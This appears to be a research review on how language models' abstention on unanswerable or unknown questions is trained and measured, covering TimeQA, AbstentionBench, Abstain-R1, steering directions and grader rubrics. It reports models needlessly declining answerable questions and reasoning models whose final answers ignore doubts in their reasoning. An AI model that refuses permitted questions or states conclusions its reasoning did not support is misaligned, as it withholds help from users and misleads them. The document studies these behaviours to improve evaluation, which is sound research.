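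### Training models to abstain on dated questions

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to abstain on questions about facts tied to particular times, such as the one about Anna Karina. They used TimeQA, which has more than 20,000 questions, each paired with a long document. Questions in the easy version tend to name an explicit time, while those in the hard version are vaguer, for example "early 1980s". Some questions have no answer in the document, and the model should reply "No Answer" to these. Because the model has the document, TimeQA tests reasoning about time rather than memory of recent events.

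The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The team first trained it on worked solutions from OpenAI's o1, 2,119 for the easy version and 1,045 for the hard one, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four responses to each question and training favoured those with higher rewards. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. A correct answer earned up to 2, one for an exact match and up to one for overlapping words. Answering an unanswerable question earned nothing, and neither did abstaining on an answerable one. (Every response could also earn half a point for its format.)

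This reward favours answering. Suppose the model would get every answerable question right, and a given question has no answer with probability u. Abstaining scores u points on average and answering scores 2(1 − u), so answering has the higher average when u is below two-thirds.

The table shows how often each model's response exactly matched the reference when it had the full document.

| Model | Easy | Hard |
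|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.06% | 10.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning only | 1.81% | 3.95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked solutions and reinforcement learning | 43.41% | 35.75% |
| GPT-4o | 39.95% | 29.95% |
| o4-mini | 44.14% | 37.12% |

The trained model beat GPT-4o but not o4-mini. GPT-4o did better on the easy version, at 45.15%, when it received only the passages relevant to the date.

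The results for abstention were more mixed. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning made the model better at recognising unanswerable questions in the easy version but worse in the hard one. How often the model abstained also depended heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in training. With the original 12.4%, it largely ignored the option to abstain, and with 50% it always abstained.

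The model's training on TimeQA didn't carry over to other tests. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that doesn't focus on dates, has 1,531 unanswerable questions in the version that Zhou and colleagues used. Before reinforcement learning, the model declined 1,266 of them, along with 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easy version of TimeQA, it declined 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. Ranking models by abstention on TimeQA would not reveal that this model had almost stopped abstaining on SQuAD 2.0.

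### Identical models, cutoffs a year apart

A simple calculation shows how much cutoffs alone can matter. Suppose two models with cutoffs a year apart answer the same 1,000 questions, of which 800 are about facts older than both cutoffs and 200 are about facts from the year between them. On facts from before its cutoff, each model answers 50% correctly and 20% incorrectly, and abstains on 30%. On a fact that changed after its cutoff, a model gives the outdated answer 80% of the time and otherwise abstains. On an event that first happened after its cutoff, a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and otherwise abstains.

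| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempt rate | Error rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later cutoff | 500 | 200 | 300 | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Earlier cutoff, if the 200 facts changed | 400 | 320 | 280 | 72% | 32% | 53% |
| Earlier cutoff, if the 200 facts are new events | 400 | 180 | 420 | 58% | 18% | 30% |

Although both models behave the same way, the one with the earlier cutoff looks more reckless if the recent questions are about changed facts and more cautious if they are about new events.

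The gap in any of these shares of all questions equals the fraction of questions dated between the two cutoffs times the difference between the rates after and before a cutoff. For errors on changed facts, the gap is 20% × (80 − 20), or 12 percentage points.

The gap shrinks as the set ages and newer models are tested on it. Suppose the set covers changes up to the end of 2025, and each of the last few years contributes 200 questions. Two models with cutoffs at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 differ by the full 12 points. If the cutoffs are mid-2025 and mid-2026, only 100 questions cover changes between them, and the gap is 6 points. If they are the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, the gap is zero. After that, the newer model may even be at a disadvantage, because some answers will have changed again and the grader will mark its up-to-date answers wrong.

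### Are AA-Omniscience's questions recent enough?

Jackson and colleagues estimate a "first answerable date" for the questions in AA-Omniscience, the month when the information needed to answer them first became public. Fewer than 120 of the original 6,000 questions (2%) first became answerable in 2025. They consider it reasonable for a benchmark to reward more recent knowledge but expect the effect to be minimal.

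They are largely right for two models with cutoffs at the start and end of 2025. With the behaviour assumed above, the models' attempt or error rates would differ by at most 1.2 points. Their scores on the Omniscience Index, which also counts the lost right answers, could differ by up to 2.2 points. That is enough to reverse a close result, such as GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, but only if the two models' cutoffs fell on either side of those questions.

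The 2% figure doesn't cover comparisons with much older models. A model whose training data ends in 2023 is also at a disadvantage on questions from 2024, and Jackson and colleagues deliberately favoured recent facts.

Models released in 2026, by contrast, have cutoffs later than nearly all the original questions. *WorldReasoner* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a cutoff of August 2025, and *TEMPO* (2026) puts that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at about February 2026. Researchers can therefore use the set to compare what such models remember with little distortion from their cutoffs, but it provides almost no evidence about how the models respond to facts newer than their cutoffs. Version 1.1 includes new questions, so its share of recent facts may be different.

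### Dating and separating the questions

The first remedy is to record when each answer became available and when it last changed. FreshQA records the year of the last change, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a study of forecasting tests, goes further by measuring the gap between each question's date and the model's cutoff. This takes extra work, and some facts, such as how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis, have no clear date. A date also can't show whether a model learned the fact. The *Minecraft* item copper horse armor was on the wiki by July 2025, months before the cutoff that *TEMPO* estimates for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yet the Qwen3.5 models scored only 8.9% on the questions about new *Minecraft* items, less than half GPT-OSS 120B's score.

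Once the questions have dates, researchers can score only facts that are older than every model's cutoff and haven't changed since. This removes most of the unfair advantage if they leave a margin of a few months to allow for unreliable cutoffs. But the earliest cutoff determines which questions count, so adding an older model to the comparison can remove questions for all the others. The score also no longer covers the recent facts that people may most want to ask about.

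Filtering separately for each model keeps more questions, but the models are then tested on different sets. *WorldReasoner* filters this way for forecasting, where researchers instead have to remove events that may be in a model's training data. Removing 65 questions lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without tools from 69.2% to 52.7%.

A benchmark can instead score recent facts separately. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), another forecasting study, has 1,942 questions that resolved before the cutoffs of all three models it tested and 827 that resolved after them. The two groups come from different collections, however, so a difference between their scores could reflect the questions as well as the dates. Facts from between the earliest and latest cutoffs belong in neither group. Questions too new for today's models will also be old for the next ones, so researchers have to keep writing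 new questions. Thakur and colleagues designed DeclineCraft so that researchers can regenerate it with a later date, although only for one video game.

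## Does declining unanswerable questions predict declining unknown ones?

GPT-4o abstained on an average of 69% of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, the second-best result among 20 models. On SimpleQA, where every question has an answer, it abstained on fewer than 2% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. So a model can decline most unanswerable questions and still guess at nearly everything it doesn't know. But when both kinds of question come from the same set, models that decline more of one kind also tend to decline more of the other.

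### Two reasons to abstain

An answerable unknown is a question whose correct answer a particular model lacks. To abstain, the model has to detect that the answer is missing from its memory, so the right response differs from model to model. An unanswerable question has no correct answer, and the model has to detect that from the question itself.

Kirichenko and colleagues give examples of several kinds of unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise, such as a question asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Others lack necessary information, as when a dog's owner asks how much Prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others have answers that nobody may know yet, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. A question can also be about something invented. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in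 Large Language Models*, use the example of who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist.

These questions require different abilities. A model that knows Mark Twain wrote the book can easily reject the Orwell question. The dog question requires arithmetic and hardly any memory. The question about the invented novel is the most similar to a question whose answer exists but is unknown to the model, because a model that has never encountered a title can't easily tell whether the book is obscure or imaginary. Declining questions about invented entities should therefore predict abstention on SimpleQA better than declining questions with missing information does.

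The two kinds of test also grade the same reply differently. If a model responds "I don't know" when asked for an obscure poet's birthday, SimpleQA would grade the reply as not attempted, while AbstentionBench would count it as a needless abstention because the question has an answer, even if the model never learned it.

### Twenty datasets, twenty models

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 datasets and kept 17. They made three more from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before each problem's final question. The 20 datasets cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They also include answerable questions, which can show whether a model abstains too often.

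The models include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but most are open-weight, and none is from Anthropic. The newest models are from early 2025, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, grades the replies. It counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, asks for clarification or corrects a false premise. For example, "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention when the question is whether winged leopards fly faster than birds. The grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time. But its instructions include the correct label for each question, along with a warning that the label may be unreliable. If the grader favors that label in borderline cases, the models' scores will be too high.

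The table shows ten of the models. Accuracy covers the answerable questions and abstention recall the unanswerable ones. Both are averages over the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 67% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
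| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall varies widely around the averages, from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, which covers topics such as future events and unsolved problems, to close to zero on MediQ, which leaves out the patient's details. Llama 3.1 8B abstains on 91% of one set of math problems with missing information, 79% of the questions with unknown answers, and 53% of those with false premises.

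The order of the models changes too, and none consistently outranks the others. o1 has a lower average than GPT-4o but beats it on two sets of false-premise questions. A high rank on one kind of unanswerable question therefore does not guarantee a high rank on another, let alone on SimpleQA.

Larger models are hardly any better at abstaining. Llama 3.1's recall is 66% with 8B parameters, 64% with 70B and 68% with 405B.

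### Does reasoning make models worse at abstaining?

The last two models in the table are existing models that developers trained further to reason. DeepSeek R1 Distill is based on Llama 3.3 70B, and its recall is 20 points lower. s1.1 is based on Qwen2.5 32B, and its recall is 28 points lower. These drops average 24 points, so the average drop of 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report is in percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively.

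These two models also weaken the correlation between accuracy and abstention. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and recall is 0.28 across all 20 models and 0.66 without these two, although most of the remaining models derive from Llama.

One of the shortened problems is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. s1.1's reasoning included several statements that the ladder's length was missing. The model then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres and gave a definite answer of 6√2 metres per second. Kirichenko and colleagues found more widely that doubts appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

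Part of the drop may come from the set-up. The team cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and then forced a final answer. For s1.1, they also inserted the words "Final Answer:", which probably discourages the model from saying that there is no answer.

The evidence on other reasoning models is weaker. o1's recall is similar to that of the ordinary models, and on the shortened science questions it was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. In Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version after each training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two points. The large drops occurred in two open-weight models, which are weak grounds for concluding that reasoning always discourages abstention.

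### Recall and needless abstention

A model that declined every question would have 100% recall, so recall means little without a measure of needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision is close to 100% for most models on most datasets, and ranking the models by a combination of precision and recall gives mostly the same order as ranking them by recall alone.

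Precision depends on the mix of questions, however. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, and a model abstains on a share R of those and a share F of the answerable ones, then

precision = uR / (uR + (1 − u)F).

Liang and colleagues' Abstain-Test has about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same datasets as AbstentionBench. DeepSeek-V3 declined 58.4% of the unanswerable questions (R) and 10.9% of the answerable ones (F). At those rates, its precision, the share of its abstentions that are appropriate, would be 84% if half of all questions were unanswerable and 22% if only 5% were. The 5% mix is probably closer to ordinary use. R and F don't depend on the mix in this way, so a table that lists both is more useful than one that lists precision.

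### GPT-4o and o1 on both kinds of test

GPT-4o and o1 have results on both AbstentionBench and SimpleQA. o1 abstained more than GPT-4o on SimpleQA (9% vs. about 1%) but less on AbstentionBench (66% vs. 69%). This reversal is weak evidence because it involves only two models, and the three-point gap on AbstentionBench could easily depend on which datasets go into the average.

The difference in abstention rates between the two benchmarks is more informative. GPT-4o declined 1.6% of the SimpleQA questions it didn't get right, and o1 declined 17% of those it didn't get right. Both models decline about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench. Some of this gap arises because a wrong answer with a strong caveat can count as an abstention on AbstentionBench but counts as wrong on SimpleQA. That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-4o's.

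Responses to OpenAI's prompt about "the allegations" against the poet Asa Benveniste suggest how a model could do well on unanswerable questions and badly on unknown ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the prompt's false premise, o3 accepted it, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer. This single example can't show how often any of these models accepts a false premise.

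AbstentionBench would count both the corrections and the refusals as abstentions, but only the corrections show that a model recognized the false premise. The Claude models may have declined because they knew little about Benveniste; they also declined to answer questions about many other real people. GPT-4o corrected the premise here, although it attempts almost every question on SimpleQA. A test of false premises would be more informative if it reported corrections and refusals separately.

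Liang and colleagues similarly check whether a model that declines also explains correctly what is wrong with the question. Qwen2.5 7B declined 47.2% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test but gave a correct explanation for only 2.3%. With five sample answers in the prompt, it declined 45.9% and explained 36.7% correctly. So a refusal without an explanation doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the fault.

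### Answerable and unanswerable questions from the same set

GPT-4o's results come from very different tests. A fairer comparison would use answerable and unanswerable questions on the same subjects, with the same prompt. Liang and colleagues didn't set out to make this comparison, but their results allow it for six existing models.

The table covers Abstain-Test and two multiple-choice sets from another benchmark, Abstain-QA. One set is about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, and the other is based on PopQA. "No answer" is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. "Missed" is the number of answerable questions the model declined divided by the number it didn't get right, which equals 100% minus the guessing rate.

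| Model | Abstain-Test, no answer | Abstain-Test, missed | Carnatic music, no answer | Carnatic music, missed | PopQA, no answer | PopQA, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 49% | 18% | 18% | 56% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 41% | 27% | 30% | 56% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 40% | 14% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 34% | 12% | 10% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 20% | 2% | 1% | 28% | 22% |
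| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 36% | 38% |

The two rankings are similar within each set. Their Spearman coefficient is 0.83 for both Abstain-Test and Carnatic music, 0.90 for PopQA, and 0.66 for the third part of Abstain-QA, which uses exam questions from MMLU.

For Carnatic music, even the rates of declining unanswerable and unknown questions match, to within 5 points for every model except DeepSeek-R1. This makes sense if the unanswerable questions are those with no correct option, which seems likely. A model that lacks knowledge of the music can't determine whether the correct option is listed, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of question.

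The rankings agree much less from one set to another, even when all the questions are unanswerable. Qwen2.5 3B declines the fewest questions on Abstain-Test but the most on Carnatic music. It also declines the most on SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable questions from online question-and-answer sites, at 82.3%. The coefficient is below 0.3 for eight of the ten pairs of these five sets. The order of these models therefore seems to depend more on the choice of set than on whether the questions have answers.

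Six models is a small sample, especially since three are Qwen2.5 models and two are from DeepSeek. A random order would reach a coefficient of 0.83 about 3% of the time. Some percentages are also based on very few questions, because DeepSeek-V3 missed only about 4% of the answerable PopQA questions. The prompt told the models that they could abstain if a question was unanswerable, so "I don't know" was the natural reply to both unanswerable and unknown questions. SimpleQA doesn't offer that option, so the agreement might be weaker there.

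### Training a model to abstain

If the two skills had a common cause, training a model on one should change the other. Liang and colleagues' own model, Abstain-R1, provides a partial test. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples, mostly from AbstentionBench's datasets, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing and "I don't know" cost 1 point. On an unanswerable one, abstaining earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation identified what was missing. (A valid format earned a further point in either case.)

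This reward discourages abstaining on answerable problems that the model cannot solve, because a wrong guess earns 0 and abstaining earns −1. If the model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable and could explain the fault, abstaining earns u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1 on average. That beats a hopeless guess only when u is above one half. A SimpleQA score that penalises errors would instead reward abstaining over a hopeless guess.

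After training, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, up from 9.4%. The results were less consistent on questions from outside the training data.

| Set | Unanswerable declined, before | Unanswerable declined, after | Answerable declined, before | Answerable declined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 35.8% | 60.6% | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| Carnatic music | 39.7% | 45.5% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
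| MMLU | 15.0% | 14.6% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

On SelfAware, the training raised the share of questions the model declined from 82.3% to 91.4%. Unlike the TimeQA training, which nearly stopped another small Qwen model from abstaining on SQuAD 2.0, this training carried over to some new subjects. But it made no real difference on MMLU, and on Carnatic music the model still declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones.

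A version trained without the penalty for needless abstention is better evidence on whether the skills are linked. Liang and colleagues don't analyse it this way, but their figures for the answerable questions in Abstain-Test show where the extra abstentions came from.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% |
| After, without the penalty | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% |
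| After, with the penalty | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% |

Without the penalty, the model learned to decline 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined twice as many answerable ones as before. About half of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers, compared with the third expected if they had fallen at random on the questions it used to answer. So learning to decline unanswerable questions also made the model decline answerable ones, somewhat more often when it would have got them wrong. These are net changes, and many of the questions test reading or mathematics, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacked a fact.

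The penalty removed most of this side effect, and the model still declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions. Training can therefore largely separate the two behaviours, even if they tend to change together. These results come from one small base model, which Liang and colleagues didn't test on SimpleQA.

### A partly shared direction

Itai and colleagues looked inside the models for a common cause of abstention. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether there was a reason to abstain. In one pair, both questions are about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one specifies the 2006 version. Other pairs swap a real entity for an invented one, or a harmless request for a harmful one.

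For each of the three reasons, they took 64 pairs of questions and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each question. In their main model, Qwen3-4B, this activity is a list of 2,560 numbers at each layer. To get an "abstention direction", they averaged the lists for the questions that called for abstention, subtracted the average for the others and scaled the result to length 1. They then added or subtracted 16 times this direction from the model's activity at a single layer while it answered other questions.

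In the middle layers, adding a direction generally made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no such effect. A direction for one reason to abstain could also affect abstention for another. The direction for harmful requests changed how the model responded to invented entities, and the one for invented entities changed how it responded to ambiguous questions. In one example, the model at first couldn't identify a "Susie Trenton" in the film *When We First Met*. With the direction for harmful requests subtracted, it named an invented actress in the role.

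The overlap is small, though. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.16 between the directions for ambiguous questions and invented entities, 0.19 for invented entities and harmful requests, and 0.09 for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so some real overlap is likely. But a similarity of 0.16 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, so the three kinds of abstention seem to share a component but remain mostly distinct.

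Itai and colleagues tested only one other model, Llama-3.2-3B, and both models are small. They wrote their test questions the same way they wrote the pairs that defined the directions. Their grader checked whether a model abstained but not whether its answers were correct.

The study also includes no questions that have a real answer the model doesn't know. Itai and colleagues call the invented-entity questions a test of "model knowledge", but the direction may simply reflect unfamiliar names, much like the name-recognition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It might not be active for a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life. Testing the direction on pairs of real questions, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, would show whether it also affects what the model does when it doesn't know an existing fact.

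## How much do the prompt and the grader decide?

GPT-4o left only 1% of SimpleQA's questions unanswered. When researchers turned 1,000 of the questions into multiple choice, added an option to abstain and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, it abstained on more than half. A benchmark's abstention figures therefore depend on its instructions as well as its questions. They also depend on how the grader labels hedged replies. Models react quite differently to a new prompt or grader, so changing either can change the rankings.

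### Two sets of instructions

SimpleQA gives the model only a question. AA-Omniscience adds the question's topic and a set of instructions, which Jackson and colleagues print in full. Under these instructions, the model should give just the answer, with no explanation. If it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, it should make that clear. The stated reason is that this is better than getting the answer wrong.

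The last instruction gives models a reason to abstain that SimpleQA doesn't. Without it, a model has to rely on what it learned in training about how much mistakes matter, which presumably varies by developer. The request for a bare answer may matter too, because a model that would otherwise have listed a few possibilities, with caveats about each, now has to pick one or decline.

Attempt rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. A difference between a model's two rates could come from the instructions, the subjects or the settings. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers have to give the same models the same questions with and without those instructions.

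### SimpleQA with an option to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came close to doing this. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, using another model to write the wrong answers. For a question about the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

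In the first round, models had to choose one of the four answer options. In the second round, they could also abstain, and the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. The table shows GPT-4o's results. The index can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when attempted | Omniscience Index formula |
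|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 63.7% | 27.4 |
| Four answers, option to abstain and warning | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 16.6 |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes in the second round, but it also gave fewer than half as many right answers. On balance, about 60% of its abstentions replaced right answers. Random abstention would have made this 64%, so GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. Its index fell by almost 11 points, even though the index is meant to reward caution.

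The test doesn't show how the AA-Omniscience instructions would change SimpleQA scores. It added the option and the warning together, so either could have caused the change, and the warning was misleading. Multiple choice also makes guessing more attractive. But the result does show that GPT-4o's 1% abstention rate on SimpleQA isn't a fixed trait of the model.

### An option called "Cerulean"

Adding an "Unknown" option can make models abstain even when the prompt contains no warning. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this by adding the option to six sets of questions, none of which needed it. In two of the sets, FLD and FOLIO, the model judges whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The other four contain multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, logic and general academic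 subjects.

| Model | Right on FLD, without "Unknown" | Right on FLD, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" on FLD | Chose "Unknown" on FOLIO | Chose "Unknown" on four-choice sets (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 22.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 15.4% | 2.6% |

When true-or-false questions included an "Unknown" option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The option made little difference on the four-choice questions. Adding it also sometimes changed the order of the models. On FLD, DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Gemini without the option and slightly lower with it. DeepSeek chose "Unknown" more often than Gemini on the true-or-false sets but less often on the four-choice sets.

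When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word about as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then asked the models again the questions on which they had abstained, this time without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take to show that the models had abstained on questions they could answer. This is only partly convincing, because guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. A model that could solve 32% of these questions and guessed on the rest would score 66%. The models had scored about 79% on the full sets, so they did tend to abstain on the harder questions.

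It is also debatable whether "Unknown" counts as abstention here. In a logic problem, it can mean that the premises don't settle the answer, which is false for these questions. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, the models attributed the choice to the question rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Answering "I don't know" on SimpleQA doesn't imply that the question is unanswerable. These results are a reason for caution about adding an abstention option to a test, but weak evidence about how a prompt changes answers to factual questions.

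### Do prompts shift every model equally?

The same prompt can raise some models' abstention rates more than others', which could change their order. In the first round of Kumaran and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, five models had no way to abstain, so their abstention rates were all zero. In the second round, all five got the same prompt. Four abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions, but Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4%, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

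Kumaran and colleagues explain these differences by proposing that a language model abstains when its confidence in its best answer falls below a threshold. They measured confidence in the first round from the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Its confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, but left most of the variation unexplained.

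The researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it answered. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Pushing its activity towards the pattern seen in confident answers lowered the rate to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 66.5%. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and about a quarter to changes in how the model acted on its confidence.

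If this account is right, changing the confidence threshold in a prompt can reorder models by abstention rate, even when every model gets the same threshold. Suppose models A and B both follow the threshold perfectly. Model A is less than 50% confident on 10% of the questions and between 50% and 75% confident on another 50%. For model B, these shares are 20% and 10%. With a threshold of 50%, A abstains on 10% of the questions and B on 20%. With a threshold of 75%, A abstains on 60% and B on 30%, which reverses their order.

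Real models don't follow such instructions perfectly. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold that ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than instructed. They estimated that when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The models also differed in how much weight they gave to their confidence relative to the threshold. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise in the threshold of 1.8 points for GPT-4o, about 1.5 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

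Gemma's figure comes from a different prompt because the one written for GPT-4o had little effect on it. With the GPT-4o prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should abstain unless it is completely certain, 13 of the paraphrases made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time. The team used the one that made it abstain every time.

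That was a sensible choice for studying how Gemma abstains, but a leaderboard that picked the best wording for each model would no longer test them under identical conditions. Using a single wording isn't neutral either, since Gemma appears to guess when it should abstain under the original prompt but to follow the instruction to abstain under the chosen paraphrase. It would be better to run every model on several paraphrases and publish the range of results.

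Some differences between models should remain when the prompt changes. For example, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" most often on both of Ling and colleagues' true-or-false sets, and by a wide margin on FLD. But two models with similar rates could easily swap ranks, as the two Qwen3 models in the medical study did when the prompt included sample answers.

### Reasoning effort

Developers often let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and this setting can affect abstention as much as the prompt does. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain less on the *Minecraft* questions, but o1 did best at medium effort on AbstentionBench's shortened science questions. More reasoning therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower abstention.

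Ling and colleagues recommend extended reasoning as a remedy for unnecessary abstention, but they don't compare different amounts of it, and their own results give some reason to doubt that it would help. Their models reasoned in writing before they answered, and a separate program extracted the conclusion from that reasoning. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", its reasoning had already reached the correct answer. This figure is rough, because the program failed to find the correct answer in about a third of all the reasoning it processed. Still, as with s1.1 and the ladder problem, the final reply in these cases didn't follow from the reasoning.

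The SimpleQA experiment doesn't help measure the effect of reasoning effort, because most of its models had to reply with a single number and no reasoning. The same model at low and high effort is best treated as two entries in a ranking, which is how Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5.

### Replies that graders find hard

A reply of "I don't know" or a single wrong name is easy to grade. To find harder replies, Haas and colleagues collected several models' answers to SimpleQA Verified and had the original SimpleQA grader label each one ten times. They set the grader's randomness high so that any uncertainty would show up as inconsistent labels, then read the replies whose labels varied most.

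Four kinds of reply stood out:

- **A correct answer with additions.** Asked who governed Assam between two dates in 1949, a model named Sri Prakasa, which was right, but added that his term continued into 1950.
- **An approximate number.** The reference answer for how many stars Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour was 200, and a model answered 180.
- **A failure to find anything.** Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, a model replied that it couldn't find such a player and suggested reasons why.
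- **A soft refusal.** Asked how many years Burt worked in his department in the series *Severance*, a model replied that the show never gives the exact number. The reference answer is seven.

The original instructions to the grader are ambiguous in each case. For example, they require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer of 200 has one significant figure, 180 is correct because it rounds to 200, but if it has three, 180 is wrong. The *Severance* reply gives no number of years, which suggests an abstention, but it also makes a claim about the show that is false if the reference answer is right.

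Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions, expanding them from 963 words to 1,124. The grader now considers only the part of a reply that directly answers the question, so the additions about Sri Prakasa no longer matter. New examples show that a reply counts as not attempted if the model fails to find any information. This isn't obviously right for every benchmark, because some such replies effectively deny that something exists when it does, as on the *Minecraft* questions.

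The new ranges for numeric answers are often more lenient than the old rule, but they can also be stricter. In an example about how many citations a paper has, the reference answer is 120,000. The original instructions accept 124,000 and 115,000, while the new range is only 118,000 to 122,000. Under both versions, "100,000" is an error, but "around 100,000" counts as not attempted and is therefore an abstention.

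### One hedged answer, two rubrics

The largest change for abstention concerns replies that list several candidates. Both sets of instructions contain almost the same example, in which the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and the reply suggests either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia.

The original rubric by Wei and colleagues counts a statement that contradicts the reference answer as an error, even if the model hedges it. Naming Jackie and Joey contradicts the reference answer, so the reply is incorrect. Under the rubric by Haas and colleagues, the grade depends on whether the reply eventually commits to one candidate. This one doesn't, so it is graded as not attempted. It would have been correct if it had settled on Malia and Sasha, and incorrect if it had settled on Malia and Jackie.

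AA-Omniscience is more lenient still. In one of its examples, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply is labeled "not attempted" because the model states that it doesn't know. By that reasoning, the same reply with only Goldman's name, which is the wrong answer, would get the same label. Under either version of the SimpleQA rubric, a hedged reply with a single wrong name would probably count as an error.

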